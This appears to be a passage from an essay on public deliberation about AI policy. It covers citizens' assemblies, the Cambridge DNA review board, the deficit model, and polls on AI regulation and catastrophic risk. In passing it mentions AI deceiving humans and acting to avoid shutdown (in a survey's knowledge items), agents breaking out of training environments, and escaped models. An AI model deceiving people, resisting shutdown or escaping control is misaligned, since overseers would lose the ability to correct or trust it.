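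In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in another poll on agents, this time with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but wary of giving them medical and financial ones. They became more open to the medical and financial tasks if the agent had to get approval before its final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. The lab announced a larger forum with more companies for 2026.

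In an October 2025 poll, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, with control groups of 273 and 67. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the law covers software that helps decide things like who gets a job or an apartment, not generative AI.

People have deliberated about how an AI agent should remember their preferences and how a landlord may use an algorithm. These are sensible questions to ask the public, but a company that wants advice on its product has no reason to ask whether it should build more powerful models at all, or how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable.

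### How organizers can steer the result

Organizers can influence an assembly by choosing the question, the experts and the options. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* objects that participants in deliberative polls can only rate options that someone else wrote. Citizens' assemblies usually draft their own, so this objection applies less to them, but they depend even more on what their members hear.

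The Swiss case shows how this can happen without any bad intentions. EPFL organized and partly paid for the assembly, an EPFL professor gave the main briefings, and one of the proposals is for long-term public funding of AI research, with EPFL as the first example. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That is good evidence that nobody bullied them, but members cannot notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. A separate association, Demoscan, ran the discussions, which protects against a pushy facilitator but does not fill gaps in the briefing.

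In Belgium, the organizers tried not to impose a point of view. They skipped the usual opening lecture because it would have framed the whole discussion, and they let members choose the themes. But the panel spent its first afternoon watching demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields such as health and defense, and a demonstration shows what a product does when it works. The oversight committee included a Microsoft employee alongside officials and academics, and other Microsoft employees were among the speakers and experts consulted.

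Participants in Switzerland, Belgium and several countries of the 2024 poll ended up more favorable toward AI. Learning about AI may have that effect. But the organizers were an AI research center, a government that wanted more digital industry, and an AI company working with a university, and a campaign group worried about extinction might well have got a different result from the same people. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research that small informed groups "are not easily manipulated by elite framing". That is reassuring about politicians' slogans, which members hear from several sides and can pick apart, but less so about organizers, who choose which sides the members hear.

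One test would be to draw two assemblies from the same pool of volunteers, then let an AI company choose the experts who brief one and the company's fiercest critics choose those who brief the other. If both assemblies still wanted independent testing of frontier models, it would be hard to argue that the organizers had steered them to that conclusion. A cheaper safeguard is to give critics and companies equal control over a single briefing and let members call their own witnesses.

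It also helps if a parliament sets the question. Ireland may provide an example, though it has been slow. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) reports that a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology in December 2025, among 85 recommendations. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and its vice chair, James Geoghegan, urged the government to act, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from his party, Fine Gael. The prime minister, Micheál Martin, explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025) that both houses of parliament would have to pass a resolution to establish the assembly.

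In October, Martin announced a forum on AI's effects at work rather than the assembly (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). Geoghegan was still proposing the assembly on November 3, so parliament had apparently not set one up by then (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026).

A single assembly would not settle the matter for long either. The Belgian panel's April 2024 conclusions, for example, take no account of agents that break out of their training environment. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent assembly on AI in Britain, which could bring in new members and revise its views. The call came from 99 invited participants, many from government, finance and universities, so it does not show that the public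 wants a permanent assembly.

### The Cambridge residents' board

None of these groups had much power. A board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had considerably more. In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory there for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some biologists, including some who worked on the technology, feared that an altered bacterium might escape and make people ill. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held crowded public hearings, and in July the city council called for a halt to the riskier experiments while the city looked into them.

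The city manager appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board rather than drawing lots. The members included a nun who worked in a hospital, a doctor, a structural engineer, a former city councillor and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University and later wrote about the episode. None of them worked with recombinant DNA. Over several months they heard scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and held a kind of mock trial, in which the scientists argued against each other and the residents acted as the jury.

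In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead. It wanted laboratories to follow the new federal safety guidelines and several stricter local rules, including staff training, checks for escaped organisms and a city committee to oversee the work. Its report also took a position similar to the consent view, saying that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks unless "an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

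The council turned the recommendations into law in February 1977. It extended the law to companies in 1981, and the city was still issuing permits under it more than 40 years later. By then, Cambridge had one of the largest concentrations of biotechnology companies in the world.

This encouraging record doesn't prove that the board made the rules last. Years of experiments without a disaster calmed most of the fears, and the federal government relaxed its own guidelines. The local rules became cheap to follow, and companies liked knowing what the city would require. Leicht's and Culpepper's arguments both imply that such a rule will survive with or without residents on a board. The board's clearest achievement came earlier, when it took about six months to get the city out of an angry dispute through a decision that neither side had written.

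The case also shows that people without scientific training can deal with a question about catastrophic risk if they hear the best arguments from both sides. But the opposing scientists could all read the same published research, while a board on frontier AI would need witnesses who know what happens inside the companies and are free to talk about it. The board would also have less control over the outcome, because a company can easily move a training run to another state, and Harvard could not easily move.

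### Must everyone else defer blindly?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont objects to giving assemblies the power to decide, even if the organizers are perfectly fair. Members start out resembling the public, but the process is meant to inform them and change their minds, so by the end they no longer think like the people they represent. Everyone else has to live with a decision whose reasons they have not considered, made by people they did not choose and cannot vote out. Lafont regards this as blind deference, and thinks it is no better when the group resembles the people deferring to it.

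Lafont argues that a citizen can't know she would have agreed with the assembly if she had been in it, because assemblies are rarely unanimous and she might have ended up in the minority.

The strength of this argument depends on the margin of the vote. By the reasoning of Lupia and McCubbins's model of advice, a large random group that backs a rule by 80 to 20 is a good guide for someone who knows nothing else about the matter, but one that splits 55 to 45 is a poor guide. The Belgian panel approved all of its messages almost unanimously, but most were so broad that few people would have voted against them, so the votes are a weaker guide than their margins would otherwise make them. On a question with serious drawbacks on both sides, such as whether to delay a new model, the vote would probably be much closer and the advice less reliable.

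The political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil give a different reply in "Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?" (2015). They argue that people already rely on others for most of what they believe about politics, so they need to rely on the right ones. An assembly is an unusually credible source of information because its members have studied the subject, have nothing to sell and do not need to win an election, and someone who trusts it for those reasons is not trusting it blindly.

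Oregon has used assemblies to advise voters, who still make the decision. Starting in 2010, panels of about two dozen voters chosen by lot spent several days studying a ballot measure, then wrote a page of findings with the best arguments for and against it. The state printed that page in the pamphlet it mails to every voter. In 2010, one panel opposed a measure on longer prison sentences by 21 votes to 3, but voters passed it with 57% of the vote.

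Lafont does not object to that, and she welcomes assemblies that start a public argument or show politicians where informed opinion differs from their policy. So the two sides disagree mainly about assemblies whose decisions are final. Lafont, Warren and Gastil could all support an assembly that published its findings on an AI testing bill before the legislature voted. Lafont would object if the same 40 people had the power to approve the release of a new model. Her objection seems to apply equally to an independent agency with that power, although a legislature can at least abolish an agency or rewrite its instructions.

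Warren and Gastil's reply works only if people hear what the assembly concluded and how it got there. Oregon could rely on a pamphlet that already went to every household with a voter. Belgium's organizers invited journalists to all three weekends, hired a photographer and a film crew, and paid online creators to cover the panel, but very few journalists came. The panel's 60 members wrote in their final text that they were surprised by how little interest the Belgian media had shown.

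## Whether learning more changes what people want

Each of the four views depends on an assumption about how learning affects opinion. Members of the Belgian panel came to trust AI much more over three weekends, but without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from what they learned.

If voters can rely on concern and trusted guides, learning more should leave most of their current opinions unchanged. If a voter backs an AI rule but would stop supporting it once she understood it, her guides have served her poorly. By contrast, paying people to study a policy in a citizens' assembly makes sense only if study often changes their judgment. The result represents everyone else only if other people would have changed their minds in the same way.

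People who would leave AI policy to experts must assume that uninformed opinion is a poor guide, either because it changes with how a question is asked or because it is firmly mistaken. They must also assume that teaching is too slow or too weak to correct it. The consent view requires the fewest assumptions, since a patient who would have agreed to an operation anyway still had a right to know what it was. But public ignorance does far more damage if understanding AI policy would change what people want.

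### The deficit model

Many scientists and officials used to think that people opposed new technologies because they did not understand them, and that teaching them would remove the opposition. Critics call this assumption the deficit model. The debate over AI has two versions of it. Some people in the industry expect the public to fear AI less once it understands the technology, while some safety campaigners expect the public to fear it more. Both could be right if they teach different facts, but not if they teach the same ones.

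The British sociologist Brian Wynne made the best-known criticism of the model in "Misunderstood Misunderstanding" (1992), a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England. Rain after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 left radioactive caesium on their hills. Government scientists at first expected no lasting problem, and when the government restricted sheep sales, it told farmers to expect the restrictions to last about three weeks. Some lasted until 2012. The scientists had assumed that the soil would lock the caesium away, as clay does, but the hill farms had peaty soil, and grass kept taking the caesium up from it. Farmers also warned that sheep fenced into small test plots would lose condition, but the scientists went ahead with the experiment and later had to abandon it.

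The farmers knew little about caesium, but Wynne thought they distrusted the scientists mainly for good reasons. The scientists had been wrong, had sounded certain and had ignored people who knew the land. In his view, people judge the institutions behind a scientific claim as well as the claim, and teaching them more science does not address their doubts about those institutions. Similarly, someone who distrusts OpenAI because it kept quiet about its agents' use of a German wiki would not trust it more after a lesson on neural networks.

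Teaching can fail for the reasons Wynne gives, but knowledge might still matter on average. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) combined 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. The surveys covered textbook knowledge, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and attitudes to science. After allowing for other differences between respondents, they found a small positive correlation of around 0.1 between general knowledge and general attitudes, which means that knowledge accounts for about 1% of the variation in attitudes.

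That result has held up well. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey and found a positive link between knowledge of science and attitudes toward it in all but one of 144 countries. But the link is less dependable for particular technologies than for science in general. Allum and colleagues describe British research in which people who knew more science liked science more but were less favorable to research on human embryos. In another study, people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology included both its strongest supporters and its strongest opponents. Knowledge may sometimes make opinions firmer without pushing them in any one direction.

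### When knowledge divides people

Climate change is a harder test, because opinion on it follows political and cultural lines. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested respondents' knowledge of basic science and gave them 14 mathematical word problems. People with higher scores rated the risk very slightly lower, with a correlation of -0.05 for science and -0.09 for mathematics. If ignorance explained low concern, they should have rated it higher.

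Kahan and colleagues then divided people by cultural outlook. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect rank and dislike interference with business, rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while "egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and collective action, rated it at 7.4. Egalitarians with better scores were a little more worried (a correlation of 0.08), while individualists with better scores were a little less worried (-0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the people who knew most, as it was for nuclear power.

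Kahan and colleagues suggest that people have a personal reason to agree with those around them. If a worker at an Oklahoma oil refinery says he is worried about climate change, his coworkers may avoid him, but his opinion has no effect on the climate. If he is good with numbers, he can find better arguments for his coworkers' view.

This finding is often overstated. The two groups were more than four points apart overall, and correlations of 0.08 and -0.12 add only modestly to that gap. The study is much stronger evidence that knowledge failed to bring the groups together than that it drove them apart.

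Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff tested the pattern on more subjects in "Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics" (2017). They used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The political divide over climate change was wider among people with more education and scientific knowledge, as Kahan and colleagues had found with different data. The religious divide over stem cell research, evolution and the Big Bang was also wider among these people. But they found little such division over nanotechnology or genetically modified (GM) food, which neither parties nor churches had made into a test of loyalty.

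The climate result holds less well outside the United States. Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues (2021) compared 64 countries and found that more educated people were usually more likely to believe in climate change. In richer countries, right-wing views weakened that link but did not reverse it. Researchers also dispute Kahan's explanation. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand point out that people who know more have usually also heard more of their own side's arguments, so they could weigh new evidence honestly and still end up further apart. In a later experiment by Kahan's group, people who were good with numbers seemed to misread figures more selectively to suit their politics, but attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results.

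In the United States, public opinion on AI still looks more like opinion on nanotechnology than on climate change. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, Democrats' and Republicans' support differed by more than ten points on only one of the 15 measures reported by party, export controls. If Drummond and Fischhoff's pattern applies, teaching people about AI should not divide them much now, but it could once the parties take opposite sides. Anyone who wants a better-informed public therefore has a reason to start teaching people before then.

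### What opponents of GM food know

Philip Fernbach and colleagues found a different pattern in "Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most" (2019). They asked a representative sample of American adults to rate their opposition to GM food and their understanding of it, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they tended to score and the higher they tended to rate their understanding. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany and for gene therapy, but not for climate change. In 2022, Nicholas Light, Fernbach and colleagues reported the same general pattern across seven subjects on which scientists largely agree.

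These studies show that ignorance and opposition are correlated, but not that one causes the other. The tests also didn't cover some of people's reasons for opposing GM food. Knowledge of genetics doesn't settle whether a few companies should control the seed supply, for example. Stronger evidence for the deficit model comes from Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019), who taught students about the science of genetic modification over five weeks. The students came to view GM food more favorably and as less risky.

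Even if that result holds for most people, it would be hard to apply to AI. Scientists broadly agree that the GM foods now on sale are as safe to eat as other food, so a researcher can say which way learning more should shift a person's views. AI experts disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, so a person who learns more could reasonably end up more or less worried.

### People who already know more about AI

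The widest differences between better- and worse-informed people come from the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, scores respondents on whether they knew which of 16 things AI could already do. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and 15% got seven or fewer. The survey described superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

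| Share who agree about superhuman AI | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to build it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| It might become impossible to control, which is a good reason not to build it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Creating abundance is a good reason to build it | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| Ending disease, aging and death is a good reason to build it | 55% | 60% | 55% |
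| It should never be built, or only once people know it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

A difference of 31 points over extinction is very large for a survey of this kind, but part of it may come from how the firm measured knowledge. The 16 abilities included deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down, and respondents gained a point for knowing that AI can already do each. The score therefore partly measures whether people believe AI has dangerous abilities, and those who do have an obvious reason to fear losing control of it.

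Low scorers were also less likely to accept many of the arguments for building AI. For example, 68% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to build AI as capable as human experts, compared with 91% of high scorers. People who rush through a survey, or often choose "not sure", will tend to get a low score and agree with fewer arguments of any kind. That can't explain all of the results, because low and high scorers generally differed more over superhuman AI's risks than over its benefits.

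The results also depend on whether knowledge is measured by a test or by people's own estimates. Bryson Gillette reports that 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, as did 46% of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert and 39% of daily users. So did 39% of people with low test scores. By these measures, people close to the technology are less cautious, and the people most reluctant to build advanced AI are more likely than others to say they know little about it.

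AI workers may understand the technology better than a 16-question test can show, or they may be defending their livelihoods. Their answers were also inconsistent. More than half supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. The survey came from a campaign group and described the controversy over superhuman AI to everyone before asking about it, so even the low scorers had some information when they answered.

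A larger academic survey found much smaller differences. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Their quiz asked respondents to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes as a feared result of AI. The 23% who got all three right supported regulation 0.26 points more strongly on a seven-point scale, after controlling for age, education, income, politics and how risky people thought AI was. People with a high level of education were 0.66 points more supportive than those with a low level, so education seems to matter more than knowing these three facts about AI.

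Lundgren and Tallberg also showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Those who passed the quiz preferred safety by a similar margin to everyone else, but they favored rules written by governments more strongly.

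People with a good education, a high income and a professional or managerial job also preferred government rules more strongly than people with none of these. But their preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker. If experts and officials mostly come from this group, they may be less cautious about AI than the public. The difference could reflect what people in this group know, but people with secure, well-paid jobs may also expect to gain more from innovation.

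Knowing about a law and wanting one also seem to be fairly separate. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Awareness of the EU's planned AI rules depended mainly on how actively people looked for information, while support for legal requirements for AI depended more on their politics and on whether they thought the EU's rules were adequate. The researchers fixed in advance which factors could influence which, so their model describes a plausible pattern but does not prove its cause.

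### Telling people more and measuring the change

Like Althaus's estimates, these comparisons can't show what would happen if the same people learned more. To find out, researchers have to inform people and see whether their answers change.

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then spent about 50 minutes answering objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

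| How much people had already heard about the risk | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Described themselves as experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

Newcomers changed most, which may have been because the arguments were new to them or because they deferred to the speaker. If they deferred, an hour with a persuasive critic of Soares might have moved them just as far the other way. The event had no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend and was unusually worried from the start. By comparison, the average answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 16.2%.

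The event provides even less evidence about policy. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterward. With so little room for agreement to rise, the event could hardly have shown that learning about a risk makes people want action on it.

In a survey in the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 American adults on several AI proposals and gave them arguments for and against, which experts from each side had reviewed. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that 79% then favored making AI programs pass a test before companies or agencies could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, and 78% favored government audits of programs already in use.

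Respondents to the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took the objections to testing seriously. The most effective objection was that federal bureaucrats would build their own bias into the tests. Each of the five arguments against testing convinced 59% to 69% of respondents at least somewhat, while each of the five arguments for it convinced 77% to 84%. Many people must therefore have found good points on both sides and supported testing anyway.

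That is encouraging for anyone who thinks ordinary people's opinions can hold up once they hear the arguments, but the program does not appear to have asked people about the policy before briefing them, so its results can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. The proposal also concerned software that makes decisions about people's lives, and the same respondents might have found it harder to judge whether to delay a frontier model.

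Randomized experiments give similar groups different information and compare their responses. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Greater concern does not necessarily mean that people want a different policy, however.

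On other subjects, information has sometimes changed policy preferences. Martin Gilens (2001) told some Americans that the crime rate had been falling, and they were less likely than other participants to want more spending on prisons. The effect was strongest among people who already knew a lot about politics, perhaps because they could see the fact's relevance. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) corrected people's overestimates of how many immigrants live in the United States, but views on immigration policy hardly changed. Many people who oppose immigration apparently have reasons other than the number of immigrants.

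Learning a fact should change someone's preference more when the preference depends on that fact. The experiment on the Federal Reserve's independence fits this pattern, because many people had not considered that less independence would give the president more power. If the same is true of AI safety, telling voters how a chatbot predicts words will probably change few views, while telling them that no law requires a company to report an escaped model might change more.

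A trial at Cornell may help to test whether learning more changes what people want. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three short videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and the third covers an unrelated economic theory. The researchers planned to measure support for regulating AI, among other outcomes. The June 2026 registration includes no results, and the two videos on technology are about jobs rather than catastrophic risk.

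### Are uninformed answers opinions?

Asking how learning changes people's opinions assumes that they already have opinions. The political scientist Philip Converse doubted this assumption in "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964). He studied interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides on that question between interviews, in both directions.

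If people had been slowly changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two, but they didn't. Converse realized that a simple model would produce this result. Suppose 30% of people have a fixed opinion and the other 70% answer as if they were tossing a coin. Everyone in the first group and half of the second, 65% in total, will give the same answer in any two interviews, however far apart. Converse concluded that fewer than a fifth of the public had a real opinion on the question about power and housing. He called the other answers "non-attitudes".

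People will even give opinions about things that do not exist. In a study by George Bishop and colleagues (1980), about a third of respondents in the Cincinnati area took a side on repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which the researchers had invented.

Later researchers thought Converse had been too harsh. Christopher Achen (1975) argued that vague questions caused much of the instability, and when he allowed for this, people's underlying opinions looked far steadier. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller proposed that most people have several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer according to whichever comes to mind. For example, a voter may worry about both engineered pathogens and meddling officials. If a question mentions only officials, her answer reflects a worry she really has but leaves out the other one.

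### Three polls on one bill

California's SB 1047 is a good case for comparing these explanations, because few voters can have known its details. The July 2024 poll that found 59% in support came from a think tank that favored regulation, and the August poll that found 28% in support came from another interested party. The American Prospect reported that the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, defended the August poll's wording as coming directly from the bill. But the bill targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small startups could afford, so the poll's warning about startups was misleading.

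The think tank then wrote a new poll with one of the bill's critics, the policy researcher Dean Ball. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the question described the bill's safety requirements, audits, new state board and possible lawsuits, then gave an argument from each side. In September 2024, 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was as high when a skeptic helped write the question. The Chamber seems to have gotten its result by leaving out the case for the bill, which fits Zaller's account.

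The opinions were still fairly soft. In the July poll, the share who were not sure rose from 22% on the bill itself to 38% when AIPI asked whether state legislators should vote for it. A later question offered only "too aggressive", "just right" and "not aggressive enough", and almost everyone chose one. Many people who had just said they were not sure must have picked an answer because the survey required one. The 60% who chose "just right" probably included many of them, since it is the natural choice for anyone without a view.

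Support also varied by provision. AIPI found that 74% backed safety measures for advanced models but only 53% backed a new state division to oversee them. Most of the difference came from people who were unsure about the division rather than opposed to it, so voters apparently had a view on the goal but not on which office should pursue it.

Naming the bill's supporters and opponents also seemed to affect opinion in September. When the pollsters listed well-known people on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. Support among Democrats had been 68%, but only 50% sided with the bill's supporters after reading that Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, was among its critics. Republicans moved much less, from 53% to 47%. The question also included new arguments, so the names may not explain the whole difference. But if such cues can move opinion on AI this easily, what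 people want from a bill depends partly on whom they hear from first.

Polls on whether California should regulate AI at all also seem to conflict, but their answers are compatible, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state law until there is one. Rosenblatt found that 51% thought AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. When the AI Policy Institute and Ball asked what should happen if Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. In June 2026, a national survey offered the option of letting states regulate AI until there is a federal law. Half of voters chose it, and only 16% would have barred states from regulating AI.

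### When the alternative changes

In the same June survey, the AI Policy Institute tested how much the question affects support by asking about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. The questions describe different policies, so wording alone does not explain the 19-point range. No more than 24% opposed oversight or chose the alternative on any question. This suggests that support for some kind of oversight does not depend on how the question is worded, at least among the online volunteers who took the survey.

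Support for a ban was much less steady. The survey offered voters several pairs of policies, and the share choosing a ban depended heavily on the other option.

| Choice offered | More popular option | Less popular option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% |
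| A ban on AI more powerful than today's or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% |
| A local data center with AI guardrails or one with no AI rules | Guardrails, 73% | No AI rules, 6% |
| A local data center with AI guardrails or no data center | Guardrails, 47% | No data center, 38% |
| A local data center with no AI rules or no data center | No data center, 57% | No AI rules, 21% |

When the alternative to a ban changed, support for banning powerful AI fell from 63% to 21%, and support for banning data centers fell from 57% to 38%. A voter with a settled opinion could give both answers. If she likes standards best, then a ban, then no rules, she will choose a ban over no rules but standards over a ban. The majorities' choices follow exactly that order for AI models and a similar order for data centers. If most people had no real opinion and answered at random, the margins would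 have been much smaller.

The guardrails in the data center result came with protections for workers, such as retraining, so some people may have chosen them to protect jobs, not for AI safety. But the pattern suggests that many voters who say they want a ban choose it because nobody has offered them regulation. The 38% who still opposed a local data center under AI guardrails may object to its noise or its use of water and electricity, which rules for AI models would not change.

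Two questions in the same survey gave very different impressions of what the public wants. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. But when the choice was between mandatory standards and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, only 21% preferred the ban. The two policies differ, since AI could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. The first question also offered no alternative, which makes agreement easier. A campaigner could use the 82% to claim that the public wants a pause, and an AI company could use the 21% to claim that it doesn't.

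## Whether people who took no part accept a citizens' assembly's decision

Many voters choose a ban on powerful AI over no rules, but prefer regulation when it is also an option. A citizens' assembly could spend several weekends comparing the options and tell those voters what it concluded. Its advice would help them only if they heard about it and thought it worth following, and would change policy only if politicians acted on it.

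The AI assemblies held so far had too little power to test whether people who took no part would accept their decisions, so the evidence has to come from other subjects. Most of that evidence concerns perceived legitimacy. Even if everyone accepted an assembly's decision, Lafont would still ask whether they had considered the reasons for it.

### British Columbia's voting system

In British Columbia, Canada, the party that came second in votes won the 1996 election, and in 2001 the winning party took 77 of 79 seats with 57% of the vote. *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia* (Pilon, 2010) recounts how the government then gave 160 residents, chosen mostly by lot, most of a year to study the voting system. They voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote (STV). Under STV, voters rank candidates and each district elects several members, which brings each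 party's share of seats closer to its share of votes.

The premier had promised to put the assembly's proposal to a referendum. In May 2005 it won 57.69% of the vote and a majority in 77 of 79 districts (Campbell, 2024, *The Magic That Happens at Citizens' Assemblies*). But the government had required 60%, so the proposal failed. When voters considered STV again in 2009, nearly 61% preferred the existing system.

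Most people who supported STV in 2005 probably knew little about it. Three months before the vote, only half of residents had heard of the assembly or the referendum, and 63% of those knew "very little" or "nothing" about STV, according to Ipsos' *BC Public Has A Lot To Learn About BC-STV*. The government had spent $5.5 million on the assembly but set aside only $800,000 to publicize the referendum.

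The assembly itself seems to have persuaded some voters who took no part in it. *Who Killed BC-STV?* (Carty, Cutler and Fournier, 2009), which draws on surveys from both referendums, found that in 2005 voters who knew about the assembly were far more likely to support STV, especially if they knew that its members were ordinary people and not government appointees. They apparently took the assembly's recommendation as a cue to vote for STV, much as Californians had used the insurance industry's position to decide what to vote against.

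According to a reform campaigner's notes on a talk by Fred Cutler, *Dr. Fred Cutler* (2009), support for STV was 22.8 points higher among people who believed that the assembly's members wanted what was best for the province. It was 12.8 points higher among those who thought the assembly represented people like them, and 7.6 points higher among those who believed that members had become experts. These figures are second-hand, and people who already wanted reform may have thought better of the assembly because it agreed with them. Still, the figures suggest that voters cared more about the members' motives than about their expertise.

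By 2009, the assembly's influence had almost disappeared, although its recommendation had not changed. Carty and colleagues found that more people knew about the referendum (66%, up from 56%), but on average they answered only 2.5 of 6 questions about STV correctly. Support for STV fell by 30 points among voters for the governing Liberals, to one in five, but by less than five points among New Democrat and Green voters. The Liberals had by then won two elections in a row under the existing system, and their voters had come to like the strong single-party governments it produced.

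The ballot question had changed too. In 2005, people voted on whether to adopt the system "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly". In 2009, they chose between the existing system and one "proposed by" the assembly, and that choice may have reminded Liberal voters of what they stood to lose.

Pilon gives the assembly less credit for the 2005 result. He thinks voters of both main parties felt insecure about their prospects that year, so many ignored their leaders' quiet opposition to reform. He also thinks the government set the 60% threshold and underfunded publicity to make reform harder. But he agrees with Carty and colleagues that voters never learned much about STV and that party interest decided the second vote.

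In 2018, the province held another referendum on proportional representation, without an assembly. Elections BC (2018) reported 38.7% in favor, almost the same as in 2009. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and fewer people voted, but it suggests that the assembly's name added very little support in 2009, though it had helped win a clear majority less than four years earlier.

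### Two Irish assemblies

Ireland's constitution used to give a fetus the same right to life as a pregnant woman, which ruled out nearly all abortions. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 members voted 64% to 36% to allow abortion early in pregnancy without restriction, according to the Gazette. Critics said the members did not represent the public. Involve's *Citizens' Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum* (2018) cites a poll from May 2017 in which only 23% of respondents seemed willing to go as far as the assembly.

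A year later, 66.4% voted to remove the ban from the constitution, on a turnout of 64% (Ipsos MRBI, 2018). The change has lasted more than eight years, though only another referendum could reverse it.

The two results are not clear evidence of the assembly's influence, because the public may have been heading the same way without it. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues found in *When mini publics and maxi publics coincide* that most members favored a more liberal law from the outset and became more liberal as they deliberated. Many voters had also decided before the official campaign began, and pollsters told the Gazette that the stories of women who had traveled to England for abortions affected people more than the campaign did. In *The death of conservative Ireland?*, Elkink, Farrell and colleagues used an exit poll to test several explanations and found effects of age and long-standing social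 divisions. The rise from 23% to 66% also doesn't measure a change of mind, because people can vote to lift a constitutional ban without wanting abortion on request.

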